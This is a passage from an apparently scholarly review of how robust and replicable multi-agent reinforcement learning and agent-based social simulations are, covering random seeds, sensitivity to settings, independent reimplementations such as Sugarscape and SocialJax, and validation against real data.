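The scores in that false-alarm test seemed to cluster around two values instead of one, and Colas and colleagues suggest this as a reason the usual tests misjudged the error rate. Such clustering is to be expected in social simulations, because many games have more than one equilibrium. If 15 of 30 populations cooperate almost always and the other 15 almost never, the average is 50%, a level of cooperation that no population shows. Suppose a new rule raises the average to 60%. It might have made everyone a little more cooperative, or it might have moved three populations from one equilibrium to the other and left the other 27 unchanged. Those are very different claims about a society, and telling them apart requires a plot of the individual runs.

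Researchers who run only a few seeds can also miss an equilibrium. If one run in five ends in conflict, the chance of seeing no conflict in five runs is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. With 30 runs, it is about 0.1%.

A bad outcome may not be an equilibrium. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on poor policies without any sign of failure. A population might be stuck in mutual defection because of the incentives in a social dilemma, or because its agents failed to learn to cooperate, which is harder. One check is to freeze every agent but one and train that one further. If it soon gets much more reward, the population had not reached an equilibrium. Another check is cross-pairing, which puts agents from separate runs together to test whether a behavior depends on the partners an agent trained with. Cross-pairing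 has mattered most in research on pricing algorithms.

Researchers can sometimes turn the variation between seeds to their advantage. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used TaxAI, a simulated economy in which 100 households learn how much to work and save while a government learns how to tax and spend. He let the government also pay every household a basic income, and compared economies with and without it. Each of 22 seeds served twice, once in each condition, and the analysis used the difference within each pair. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations across seeds in the two conditions and $\rho$ is now the correlation between the paired outcomes, the variance of the estimated effect is

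$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}.$$

With unrelated seeds the last term disappears. When the two standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by $1-\rho$.

In Sharma's experiments, the correlations for output and wealth inequality ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the simulated government's reward combined output with equality, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The paired analysis gives a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for this change. Treating the same 44 runs as unrelated gives an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

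Sharma suggests that the economies fall into a few distinct fiscal regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that the basic income only adjusts outcomes within it. As evidence, he reports that two economies with the same seed typically differed in output by less than 15% of the variation across seeds. The pattern is weaker for wealth inequality, where the figure was 50 to 70%.

If this explanation is right, pairing would help less when a rule moves some populations into another regime, because the paired runs would resemble each other less and their correlation would drop. Pairing gains nothing at zero correlation and makes the estimate worse at negative correlation. The seed also has to control the same random events in both conditions, which is hard to arrange when the two programs draw their random numbers in a different order. Even when the interval around the average effect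 is narrow, the rule may reduce inequality in one regime and raise it in another.

### Settings that resemble psychology and settings that don't

Researchers can interpret some learning settings as human traits, with the discount factor as patience, the learning rate as how readily someone changes a habit, and the amount of exploration as willingness to experiment. Other settings, such as the replay buffer and parameter sharing, exist to make training faster or steadier, and few people would describe either of these as a theory of human nature. A replay buffer stores past experience from which an agent keeps relearning. With parameter sharing, all the agents use a single network, which learns from everything that happens to any of them.

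Replay buffers and parameter sharing still act as assumptions about the simulated society. With a large replay buffer, agents keep responding to their partners' old behavior well after those partners have changed. Under parameter sharing, what one agent learns changes all the others at once. Two agents who see the same thing also choose with the same probabilities, so no agent can be stubborn or hold a grudge unless the rest do too. Programs also commonly reduce exploration on a fixed schedule, which makes the whole society experiment less at the same time.

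Researchers can change the simulated world, as well as the agents, for convenience. TaxAI originally ended an episode whenever households and government together used more than the economy produced. With a basic income, episodes kept ending this way during training, so Sharma replaced the rule with a penalty on the government's reward. This made the experiment possible, but it also let the simulated country overspend for a time. In most runs the penalty stopped applying after early training, so the change may have done little harm here, but readers need to know about it.

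Psychological interpretations of learning settings are less secure than they look. At the usual discount factor of 0.99, an agent gives almost no weight to rewards 500 steps away. If each step represents a second of walking, those rewards are less than ten minutes away, and it would be odd to call the agent patient. Researchers use 0.99 mainly because agents learn well with it. Those who interpret it as patience need to say how long a step lasts in the society being modeled, but they seldom do. In simulations that use language models, the wording of the prompts is a similar hidden setting.

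### Gathering and Wolfpack

The 2017 study by Leibo and colleagues is a useful case because it varied both the simulated worlds and the agents. In Gathering, one of its games, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back a set number of steps after it is collected. Each player also has a beam, and two hits temporarily remove the rival from the game. Hitting earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

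Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or where hits removed the rival for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful and removals short. The researchers conclude that in this game conflict can emerge from competition over scarce resources.

The payoff matrices used peaceful policies from the plentiful worlds and aggressive ones from the scarce worlds. When the resulting game was a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. The temptation is to remove the rival and take all the apples, and the fear is of being the only peaceful player. Two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does.

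In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. The rationale is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers. The wolves hunted together more when the group bonus was larger and when the rewarded distance was greater. Sometimes they learned to meet first and then go after the prey, and sometimes the wolf that found the prey learned to wait for the other. Depending on the bonus and the distance, the payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma or one of two milder dilemmas: Chicken, where the only motive to defect is greed, or Stag Hunt, where the only motive is fear.

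A third experiment changed the agents. Leibo and colleagues compared higher and lower values of three settings, with these results:

| Setting increased | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | more aggression | more lone hunting |
| Amount of stored experience | less aggression | less lone hunting |
| Network size | more aggression | less lone hunting |

In Gathering, agents with a higher discount factor learned to fight more, probably because removing a rival benefits an agent only later, when it can eat the apples without competition. If the discount factor is interpreted as patience, this result is surprising, because in the textbook theory of repeated games patience makes cooperation easier to sustain. The scarcity finding still held up fairly well. When apples were extremely plentiful, even agents with the higher discount factor didn't learn to fight, because a single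 agent couldn't have eaten the apples fast enough to benefit from removing its rival.

The agents' experience is stored in a replay buffer, which here held either 100,000 or a million steps, roughly 100 or 1,000 episodes. Buffer size is not a plausible cause of war, yet the larger buffer made agents more peaceful. Leibo and colleagues think that extra experience of the other player helps an agent dodge more than it helps it aim, and that it helps the wolves in Wolfpack coordinate.

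Network size was the only factor that had opposite effects in the two games. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so a larger network makes it easier to learn to fight. In Wolfpack, hunting together is the harder skill, so a larger network makes it easier to learn to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues say that one may interpret network size as the agents' "cognitive capacity". A researcher who had studied only Gathering might therefore have reported that cleverer agents are more aggressive, when Wolfpack shows the reverse. Together, the games support a better claim, that added capacity favours whichever strategy is harder to learn, but the evidence is limited to two games and two network sizes. The paper also doesn't state how many independent runs each point is based on, so readers can't calculate a bound like those in the first table. Leibo and colleagues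 say the agents represent at most the part of cooperation that people do out of habit.

### One network for 900 agents

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested parameter sharing directly. They placed 900 agents on a 30 by 30 lattice with opposite edges joined, and had each agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours at every step. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1+D$ and the cooperator gets $-D$, so a higher $D$ makes the dilemma harsher. An agent sees only its own and its four neighbours' actions from the previous step.

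All 900 use the same network, which estimates a value $Q_C$ for cooperating and $Q_D$ for defecting. An agent cooperates with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q_C-Q_D)/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of exploration. If the network values cooperation 0.1 above defection, an agent cooperates 73% of the time at $\tau=0.1$ and 52% of the time at $\tau=1$. The temperature falls during 95,000 steps of training. Weng and Lee then switched learning off, set the temperature to 0.1 for everyone and measured cooperation over 5,000 more steps. Any difference they found is therefore something that training left behind, and not just the noise of agents still experimenting.

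Averaged over 30 seeds, cooperation fell as early exploration increased, and it fell further in harsher dilemmas. The network's values for the two actions drew closer together until they were nearly equal. The decline appeared on larger lattices too, and according to the paper it persisted under other learning rates, optimisers and buffer sizes.

The smooth decline in the 30-seed averages doesn't rule out sporadic failures, although Weng and Lee take it as evidence against them. If cooperation either held or collapsed in each run, and the share of runs where it collapsed rose steadily with exploration, the average would decline just as smoothly.

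To test whether sharing a network was responsible, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. For every level of exploration, they looked for the harshest dilemma in which cooperation stayed above a fixed threshold. With one network, this limit fell steadily as exploration rose. With ten, it fell at first and then partly recovered, so grouping made cooperation less sensitive to exploration. But it did not restore cooperation. The societies with ten networks cooperated so much less to begin with that the threshold had to be set at 15% for them, compared with 55% for the single network. The comparison also changes both the number of networks and the number of agents each network learns from, which falls to a tenth.

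Another remedy was to give the network training progress and the current temperature as inputs. With both inputs, cooperation no longer declined as exploration rose. This suggests that the decline occurred partly because agents could not distinguish a defecting neighbour from one that was only exploring.

The effect of who plays whom is less clear. The paper's abstract says that random networks of neighbours eliminate cooperation, but its results for random networks are almost the same as for the lattice. Only a "small-world" network, which has some long-distance links, had low cooperation at every level of exploration.

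The results support the claim that populations whose members experiment more cooperate less when all the agents share one network, and support it much less clearly when the population has ten networks. They don't justify extending the claim to human societies, because no condition gave each of the 900 agents its own network, which is the arrangement that resembles a human society.

### How much settings matter in engineering tasks

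Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) report the largest number of experiments, 82,620, in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used three standard algorithms and 15 settings. The total comes from multiplying 5 seeds, 18 tasks, 34 variants of the settings and 27 test conditions. Everything works normally in one test condition, and in the other 26 the agents must cope with or recover from disturbances such as noisy observations. Each trained team went through all 27 conditions, so there were 3,060 separate training runs, five for each combination of task and variant.

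In 9 of the 18 tasks, the settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm. Parameter sharing, which many researchers switch on by default, lowered performance on average, but its effect depended heavily on the task. Switching it off cut the score from 18.6 to 11.6 in one small StarCraft battle, but raised the score from 12,256 to 17,261 for a simulated ant-like robot whose joints are separate agents.

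None of the 18 tasks is a social dilemma. The agents are robot hands passing objects, drones flying in formation, vehicles and traffic signals, or devices that steady the voltage in a power grid. The agents in each task all receive the same reward, so none can gain at the expense of the rest, and "cooperation" in this paper means the team's score when nothing goes wrong. The figure of 9 in 18 therefore isn't an estimate for games like Clean Up. But it is a reason to be suspicious when a paper trains two populations with different algorithms and attributes the difference in their societies to the algorithms. The settings used with each algorithm may have produced that difference.

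Researchers can also select their results unintentionally when they choose settings, because most people try several and keep what works. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found in single-agent tasks that almost every setting they tried affected performance, and that the best values depended on the seeds used to find them. They recommend choosing settings on one group of seeds and reporting results on another. Social simulation needs a further precaution, because if "what works" means that the agents cooperate, tuning selects for cooperation, and fresh seeds won't undo that. A researcher could instead choose settings by how quickly a lone agent learns to collect apples, which at least doesn't select for the social outcome directly.

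### Measuring sensitivity

The simplest way to study settings is to start from the defaults and change one at a time, as Li and colleagues did. This takes little compute and the results are easy to interpret, but it tests only settings close to the defaults and misses those that matter in combination. For example, Li and colleagues found that lower discount factors gave mixed results on their own but did well together with other changes, especially in tasks with short episodes.

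Global sensitivity analysis varies all the settings together over their whole ranges. The usual summary is the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. If $Y$ is the outcome and $X_i$ is one of the settings, the index is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{X_i}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

To compute the index, one holds $X_i$ at some value, averages the outcome over all the other settings, and repeats this for other values of $X_i$. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the outcome's total variance.

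Here is an invented example with two settings. Each figure is the cooperation rate averaged over many seeds, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| | Low exploration | High exploration |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 80% | 20% |
| Separate networks | 30% | 30% |

Cooperation averages 0.40 overall, with a variance of 0.055. Averaged over the two kinds of network, it is 0.55 with low exploration and 0.25 with high. The variance of those two numbers is 0.0225, so the index for exploration is $0.0225/0.055$, or 41%. The averages for shared and separate networks are 0.50 and 0.30, which gives an index of 18%. The remaining 41% comes from the interaction between the two settings, since exploration affects cooperation only when the agents share a network.

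Someone who changed one setting at a time, starting from separate networks and low exploration, would have seen no effect of exploration and concluded that it was harmless. If they had started from a shared network, they would have concluded that exploration was decisive. To catch such cases, analysts also report a total-effect index, which combines a setting's own effect with every interaction it takes part in. In the example, the index is 82% for exploration and 59% for the network. These add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

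These percentages depend on the ranges the researcher chose. If the study varies exploration only a little, the index for exploration will be small, even if a large change would destroy the result. If each combination of settings is run only once, variation between seeds inflates the total variance and can be mistaken for an interaction between settings.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. A standard scheme for estimating both indices with $k$ settings takes $N(k+2)$ runs, where $N$ is usually in the hundreds or more. With 15 settings and $N=500$, that means training 8,500 populations. Li and colleagues used about 230,000 hours on graphics processors to train and test 3,060 teams. A method that needs fewer runs fits a statistical model to them and divides up the variance in the model's predictions. Eimer and colleagues used this method and found that one or two settings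 accounted for most of the variation in each task, though these settings differed between tasks. They found few complicated interactions in the two simple tasks where they looked for them. We don't know whether this holds when many agents learn at once, and the results on shared networks give some reason to doubt it.

### What stability proves

A result that passes all of these checks has earned some credit, according to a classic argument by the biologist Richard Levins, who defended simplified models of complex systems in 1966. He recommended treating one problem with several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify in different ways. His summary, quoted by the philosopher Schupbach, was "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If the models agree, the result depends on what they share and not on the details of the simplifications.

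Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. If we know one of the models is true, whatever they all imply must be true, but we almost never know that. If we know they are all false, it is hard to see why their agreement should count as evidence. If we don't know whether any is true, we can't find out from their agreement, since they may agree only because they share a mistake.

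The objection is strong for trained agents, since nobody thinks that people learn by any of the available combinations of replay buffer, learning rate and network size. The models are all false in that respect, and they are not very independent either, because thirty seeds of one program differ only in their random numbers. The philosopher Hudson distinguishes Levins's kind of argument from convergence arguments, which rest on conditional independence. For example, two strangers who describe the same car crash are convincing because each of them was there, but none of the thirty simulation runs has had any contact with the village it is supposed to represent.

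Levins's method can still rule out suspected causes of a result. A reader may suspect that agents in Gathering fight over scarce apples only because of their discount factor, and a run with another discount factor can test that. The more plausible the suspicion, the more useful the test. Going from 30 seeds to 300 doesn't address a worry about parameter sharing. The method also can't test assumptions that stay the same in every run. Agents in every silly-rules population with a taboo earned a bonus for punishing, so the agreement among those populations is no evidence that punishment would emerge without the bonus.

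A result that changes across settings also needs interpretation. If it changes with the replay buffer, a choice made for convenience was driving the simulated society's behavior, and the researcher should narrow the claim or drop it. If it changes with something that has a human counterpart, such as patience, the change may be the study's most interesting finding, because it can become a prediction about people. If patient people turned out to be quicker to drive off a rival in a game like Gathering, that would be a striking success for the model. Some real societies may also be fragile, so a result that holds only in a narrow range of settings might still be true of a society within that range, but establishing this requires measurements of that society.

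If the program contains an error, the result can still look robust when the seeds and learning settings are changed, because every run contains the same error.

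## What does an independent reimplementation show?

Finding an error that every run shares requires comparing the program with something outside it. The easiest check is to rerun the original code. This can show that the code doesn't produce the published figures, perhaps because the paper lists the wrong settings, but it will also repeat any bug. A researcher can instead write a new program from the published description. If the results differ, one of the programs has a bug or the description leaves something out. This can expose errors like the one in the 2018 appendix on Clean Up, whose formula makes apples grow faster in a dirtier river. The most ambitious check is to see whether a model built for another purpose gives the same result, which tests whether the result depends on the rest of the original design.

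In *Making Models Match*, Wilensky and Rand (2007) list six ways a reimplementation can differ from the original model, ordered from least to most likely to change the results: date, hardware, programming language, modelling toolkit, algorithms and authors. New authors come last because they have only the description to work from.

### Axelrod's villages inside Sugarscape

Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, made the first systematic comparison of two separately built social models, which they called *docking*, by analogy with spacecraft. One of the two was Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Each site on a square grid is a village with cultural attributes such as dress or language. The standard version has five attributes with 15 possible values each. At each step, the program picks a village, one of its neighbours and one attribute at random. If the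 two villages have the same value for that attribute, the first copies the neighbour's value for another attribute on which they differ. Similar villages therefore influence each other often, and villages with nothing in common never do. The run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. Several cultural regions can survive, and their number first rises and then falls as the grid gets larger.

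Sugarscape, by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, is a much more complex model than Axelrod's, with agents that move, eat sugar, trade, fight and reproduce. Epstein and Axtell switched off these behaviors, put an agent on every site and added Axelrod's copying rule, working from a draft of his paper without his code. On a 10 by 10 grid, Axelrod's program ended with an average of 20.0 regions and Sugarscape with 21.3, over ten runs each. The difference was not significant on a standard test, nor were the differences with other numbers of attributes and values.

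To compare grid sizes, the team used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x \,\lvert F_1(x) - F_2(x)\rvert.$$

With 40 runs on each side, a gap above 0.304 is significant at the 5% level. The gap was 0.225 on a 5 by 5 grid, 0.175 on a 10 by 10 grid, and 0.5 on a 20 by 20 grid, so only the last was significant. On the 20 by 20 grid, Axelrod's program averaged 16.25 regions and Sugarscape averaged 9.23.

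The discrepancy came from how the two programs choose which agent acts next. Sugarscape gives every agent one turn, in random order, before anyone gets another, while Axelrod's program draws an agent at random each time. In $n$ such draws, the share of the $n$ agents that never act is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%, and another 26% act more than once. Axtell and colleagues had noticed the difference but judged it too small to matter, because they expected most agents to act exactly once. After they switched Sugarscape to random draws, the discrepancy disappeared.

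Axtell found another difference two months later, while preparing to write up the results. In Axelrod's model the active village changed itself, but in Sugarscape the active agent changed its neighbour. Sites at the edge of the grid have fewer neighbours, so they had fewer chances to change under Sugarscape's rule.

From this experience the team distinguished three standards of equivalence:

- **Numerical identity:** the two programs produce the same numbers. Programs that make random draws will rarely do this.
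- **Distributional equivalence:** statistical tests can't tell the two sets of results apart.
- **Relational equivalence:** the results show the same internal relationships, such as a measure that falls as the population grows.

Before the fix, Sugarscape failed the distributional standard on the largest grid. It still met the relational standard, because in both programs the 20 by 20 grid ended with fewer regions than the 10 by 10 grid, which was the pattern Axelrod cared about most.

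Axtell and colleagues point out that their tests make it easier to declare two models equivalent when researchers do fewer runs, because a difference is then harder to detect. A better procedure is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and to accept equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

Because the team had installed Axelrod's rule in Sugarscape, they could also test the effect of movement, which a plain copy of his model would not have allowed. When they let 100 agents move around again, the average number of surviving cultures fell from about 20 to 1.1. When they paired agents at random regardless of location, only one culture ever survived. A preference for copying similar neighbours therefore preserves diversity in this model only if agents don't move. The whole exercise took Axelrod and Axtell about 60 hours.

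### Four differences in a simple model

Wilensky and Rand describe their attempt to replicate Axelrod and Hammond's model of ethnocentrism. Agents of four colours live on a 50-by-50 grid. Each has one rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and another for neighbours of other colours. Helping lowers the helper's chance of reproducing by 1 percentage point and raises the recipient's by 3. Offspring inherit their parent's colour and rules, with occasional mutations. By the end of a run, about 76% of agents were ethnocentric, meaning they helped only neighbours of their own colour. If all four strategies had done equally well, the figure would have been about 25%.

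Wilensky wrote his first version while listening to Axelrod give a talk. It seemed to confirm the result, but a closer comparison found significant differences. The search for the cause went as follows:

1. In the copy, two neighbours chose simultaneously whether to help, while in the original they took turns. Rand changed this and the results stayed the same. He and Wilensky then proved that it could make no difference.
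2. One of Axelrod's students had added measures to the copy and misread a variable called "cc-count". She took it for the number of cooperative acts, but it was the number of altruistic agents. With the correct measures, the match got worse.
3. In the copy, agents reproduced before they interacted, so new immigrants had no chance to raise their reproduction rate first. This made the population smaller and the results more variable.
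4. The copy let agents reproduce in the same order at every step, so the agents at the top of the list always had first pick of the empty sites.

| Average over ten runs | Original | First copy | Correct measures | Final copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts consistent with ethnocentrism | 88.47% | 88.09% | 86.97% | 88.71% |
| Cooperative acts | 74.15% | 79.65% | 80.01% | 76.77% |
| Ethnocentric agents | 76.31% | 69.14% | 67.78% | 74.73% |

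(The 86.97 is probably a misprint for 82.97, which fits the paper's test statistic exactly.)

The final copy still had significantly more cooperation than the original. Wilensky and Rand set this aside because the original claim was about ethnocentrism, which is reasonable but means they relaxed the standard after seeing the result. The match on ethnocentric agents is also imprecise. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval of −1.8 to 4.9 percentage points for the difference, so ten runs per side can't rule out a gap of nearly five points. The search for differences between the models ended once their outputs roughly agreed, so others that cancel out may remain. The main conclusion is much safer than the exact figures, because ethnocentric agents were a clear majority in every version.

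Wilensky and Rand recommend writing a first version of the reimplementation before contacting the original authors, because gaps in the model's description show up only when someone tries to work from it. They also warn that someone who reads the original code too early may unconsciously adopt its authors' habits.

### A replication that failed, and then succeeded

A disputed model of trust is closer to MARL because its agents learn. In 2002 Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato proposed it to explain why Americans trust strangers more than Japanese people do. Its 1,000 agents live in neighbourhoods and choose whether to deal with a neighbour or enter an open market, whether to trust their partner, and whether to cheat. They learn from their own payoffs and from successful neighbours. Trust in strangers rose when some agents moved between neighbourhoods but collapsed when nearly all of them did.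 Macy and Sato wrote that this raised "a warning flag for the U.S."

Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, rebuilt the model from the article and had to guess at several points. For instance, the article says that agents give the "appropriate" signal before a deal, which leaves open whether a cheat reveals or hides the intention to cheat. Their copy reproduced the rise in trust but not the collapse behind the warning.

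In *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*, Macy and Sato (2008) conceded that some descriptions were unclear. The two sides disagreed about whether anyone had asked for the source code. Macy and Sato also argued that the reimplementation supported their explanation better than the original did, because in the reimplementation, trust only ever rose with mobility. They said that readers should regard their experiments "only as existence proofs", meaning that they showed what is possible. That is a fair reading of what the model could support, but a warning to a real country needs stronger support.

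Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, then used the original source code to write a second copy of the model, ran it with the original seeds and got closely matching results. He also found that agents who had just moved didn't update their willingness to enter the market until they had spent a full round in their new neighbourhood, an assumption that was probably unintended. Without that delay, mobility had no effect on trust in strangers. Macy and Sato responded by lowering the learning rate from 1.0 to 0.5, and the effect came back. Trust nearly doubled as mobility rose from 0 to 0.2 and then declined, whereas in the original the decline began only at 0.9.

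So the second copy matched because it contained the same questionable delay. The match confirmed what the program did, but it did not support the theory about Japan and the United States. How much mobility was "too much" depended on a learning rate that nobody had measured in either country. The remaining claim is that mobility can raise trust among agents who learn in certain ways.

### A copy that matched a doubtful model

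DomWorld is a model of primate societies by the primatologist Hemelrijk. Bryson, Ando and Lehmann (2007), in *Agent-based modelling as scientific method*, rebuilt it successfully but then found that it did not match the behaviour of real macaques.

DomWorld usually has eight agents, four male and four female, each with a dominance value. When agent $i$ fights agent $j$, it wins with probability $D_i/(D_i+D_j)$, where $D$ is the dominance value. Its value then changes by

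$$\Delta D_i = \left(w_i - \frac{D_i}{D_i+D_j}\right) \times s,$$

where $w_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $s$ stands for the intensity of aggression. Expected results change little, while upsets change a lot. With a high $s$ the dominance values spread out, which Hemelrijk interprets as a despotic species, and some females come to outrank males. This happens more when males are drawn to fertile females, because the two sexes then fight more often and there are more upsets. The model thus offers a simple explanation of why males give way to fertile females, with no need for the males to be trading food for sex.

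Hemelrijk's code was not public, so Bryson and colleagues worked from her papers. Their copy reproduced the main patterns, although they judged this largely by comparing typical single runs with her graphs, a relational standard. They then asked what each part of the model corresponds to in real animals. Males start with a dominance value of 16 and females with 8, so at first a female wins one in three fights against a male. Among despotic macaques, such upsets almost never happen, and adult ranks seldom change. The model's explanation also requires females to fight more when fertile, but observers of Tonkean macaques, a tolerant species, found that they do not.

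Agreement between the two programs, however close, could not have revealed this. But rebuilding the model showed Bryson and colleagues which assumptions drove its results, and so which facts about macaques to look up. It also helped them salvage part of the model. When they kept the dominance values fixed, dominant agents still ended up in the middle of the troop, as dominant animals do in real troops.

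### Rebuilding Clean Up and Harvest

Reimplementing a MARL study involves rebuilding both the game and the learners, and either can cause a mismatch with the original results. In 2019 Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues released open-source versions of Clean Up and Harvest. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, so greedy players can strip a patch permanently.

In *train_baseline might not working in cleanup environment*, a post on the project's issue tracker, joonleesky (2019) reported that every agent in Clean Up was stuck at zero reward even after 20,000 episodes. A researcher who had used the games at DeepMind replied that zero was the normal score for selfish agents with that learning algorithm. If one agent learns to clean, the others eat the apples before it can reach them, so it learns to stop cleaning. The same researcher had once published a higher score for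 selfish agents and attributed it to an unusually extensive search over learning settings. The project's developers also said they had found a few bugs.

After some tuning, joonleesky got cooperation from agents with inequity aversion, the mixture of guilt and envy from the 2018 study. But in a later test with five seeds and the same settings, agents cooperated in only one run. One success in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The report is also informal, written by a self-described beginner, and doesn't show whether the problem lay in the rebuilt game, the algorithm, the settings or the original finding. The training scripts might have helped, but another user was still looking for them in November 2020.

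SocialJax, the 2025 suite by Guo and colleagues, is a more thorough rebuild, but its maps differ from those in DeepMind's Melting Pot, the collection from which it mainly derives, and its agents see a grid of numerical codes. Guo and colleagues compare the speed of the two suites but not how agents behave in them. SocialJax is 50 to 140 times faster in Clean Up. They also note that the code for Melting Pot's baseline algorithms is not public, so an exact comparison would be difficult.

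Some published results do carry over. Selfish agents in SocialJax's Clean Up also score zero, but they score far more when their rewards depend partly on one another's. Guo and colleagues tested two such schemes. Under "reward exchange", agents pass part of each reward to the others. The average return was 0 with no exchange, 1,780 when another player's apple was worth half as much to an agent as its own, and only 970 when all apples counted equally. Under "social value orientation", an agent loses reward when the balance between its own and others' earnings departs from a target. The return kept rising as the target became more altruistic, from 0.02 to 1,410.

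The finding that some concern for others gets the river cleaned therefore still holds with a different program, learning algorithm and reward formula. The stronger claim that more concern is always better is true for only one of the two formulas. SocialJax doesn't include the guilt and envy terms from 2018, so it doesn't answer the question joonleesky raised.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) changed the games much further. In its version of Clean Up, the players are language models that must work out which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste, and there are more than 57 million possible sets of rules. In teams of five, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. This resembles the 2018 result in which two agents out of five did most of the work, but it is not a replication, because the game and the players are different. In its version of Harvest, every team eventually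 used up the apples.

### One economy, built twice

Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, compared a MARL model with a language-model simulation of a similar world. The MARL version extends the AI-Economist, where agents gather wood and stone, trade, build houses and pay taxes set by a learning government. The other version uses Concordia, a framework in which language models propose actions and a "game master", also a language model, determines what happens. In each version, Dizaji set up a fully libertarian system of government, a fully utilitarian one, and one in between based on voting.

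In the MARL economy, agents built the most houses relative to their trading under the intermediate system. In the language-model economy, they built more relative to trading under the utilitarian system when the game master's priority was equality, and under the libertarian system when it was productivity.

The two models' findings may not conflict, although they appear to fail even the relational standard. The MARL result is about the ratio of building to trading, while the language-model results are about amounts. In the libertarian case, agents built more and also traded more, which could have raised or lowered the ratio. If the findings do conflict, there is no way to tell why, because the worlds differ in their agents, their governments and how actions take effect. Axtell and colleagues could trace their one mismatch because they had first removed nearly every other difference. Dizaji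 calls the project exploratory and says its findings need further evaluation.

### The standard each claim needs

Orzack and Sober's objection also applies to rebuilt programs, whose results may match only because the programs share a mistake. In the rebuilds of Clean Up that train their agents, the agents begin with no experience and cannot talk. If people keep rivers clean mainly by talking to one another, the results of all these programs could match perfectly even though every program leaves out the real cause. How closely the results need to match depends on the claim.

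Getting exactly the same numbers is useful mostly for checking software. An exact match can confirm that the released code produced the published figures, but it adds no support for a claim about people.

A possibility claim requires less than relational equivalence. One independent program has to produce the outcome under conditions that are completely stated. Macy and Sato's article didn't mention the delay for newcomers, so until Will found it, nobody could say exactly what the model had shown to be possible.

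A claim about a mechanism requires the two programs to be relationally equivalent even under interventions. If the claim is that guilt keeps the river clean, removing guilt should leave the river dirty in both programs. A model with a different design is more useful here than a faithful copy because it can reveal hidden conditions that the result depends on, as Sugarscape did when its agents began to move.

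If a claim predicts only the direction of an effect, the two programs must agree on that direction. If it predicts the size, they must be distributionally equivalent within a margin smaller than the predicted effect. A gap of five percentage points between the programs is acceptable for the claim that most agents become ethnocentric, but too large for a forecast that some change will raise their share by three points. When runs settle into different equilibria, the programs must match in more than their averages.

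A policy claim requires the programs to agree on the intervention's effect, so they must be compared both with and without it. Their results may match closely under present conditions and still diverge when a new rule changes what agents can gain. The programs should also rank the available options the same way. If a public board listing each household's cleaning hours works best in one program and fines work best in the other, a village has no reason to act on either result until someone finds out why they differ.

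## How are simulated societies tested against data?

Agreement between programs can't show whether a model resembles a real society, so researchers have to measure that society and compare the measurements with the model.

### Four layers of comparison

Suppose a researcher has built a model of farmers who share an irrigation canal. Data can bear on it at four layers:

- **Inputs.** The model contains a rule for how much crops suffer as silt builds up. The researcher measures yields beside clean and silted stretches of the real canal and compares them with the rule.
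- **Individual behaviour.** The researcher records situations in which real farmers decided whether to clean, puts a simulated farmer in each of them, and counts how often the choices agree.
- **Overall patterns.** The researcher compares how unequally households divide the work in the simulated village and in the real one.
- **Predictions on new data.** The researcher fits the model to ten villages, then predicts the hours of cleaning in an eleventh before looking at its records.

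A model can match data on individual behavior but not on the overall pattern, or the reverse. The wrong rules for individuals may still produce the right pattern, because different rules can lead to the same outcome (equifinality). Accurate rules can also produce the wrong pattern if the model misrepresents who meets whom. Bharathy and Silverman (2012), in *Holistically Evaluating Agent Based Social System Models*, quote the sociologist Nigel Gilbert's view that complete validation must cover both levels. They also describe a common practice that falls well short of this, in which researchers tell a story about the patterns in a simulation and treat the model as validated if the story fits the real world.

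Prediction on new data is the hardest test to pass by accident, because the modeller can't have adjusted the model to fit results that nobody had seen. This only works if the data are new. A researcher who tries twenty versions of the model on a village held out for testing and reports the best one has used that village for fitting.

### Calibration

Modellers cannot directly measure some inputs, such as how strongly farmers dislike doing less than their neighbours, so they look for the values that make the simulation resemble the data. This is called calibration, which *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) defines as minimising a measure of discrepancy over the possible parameter values.

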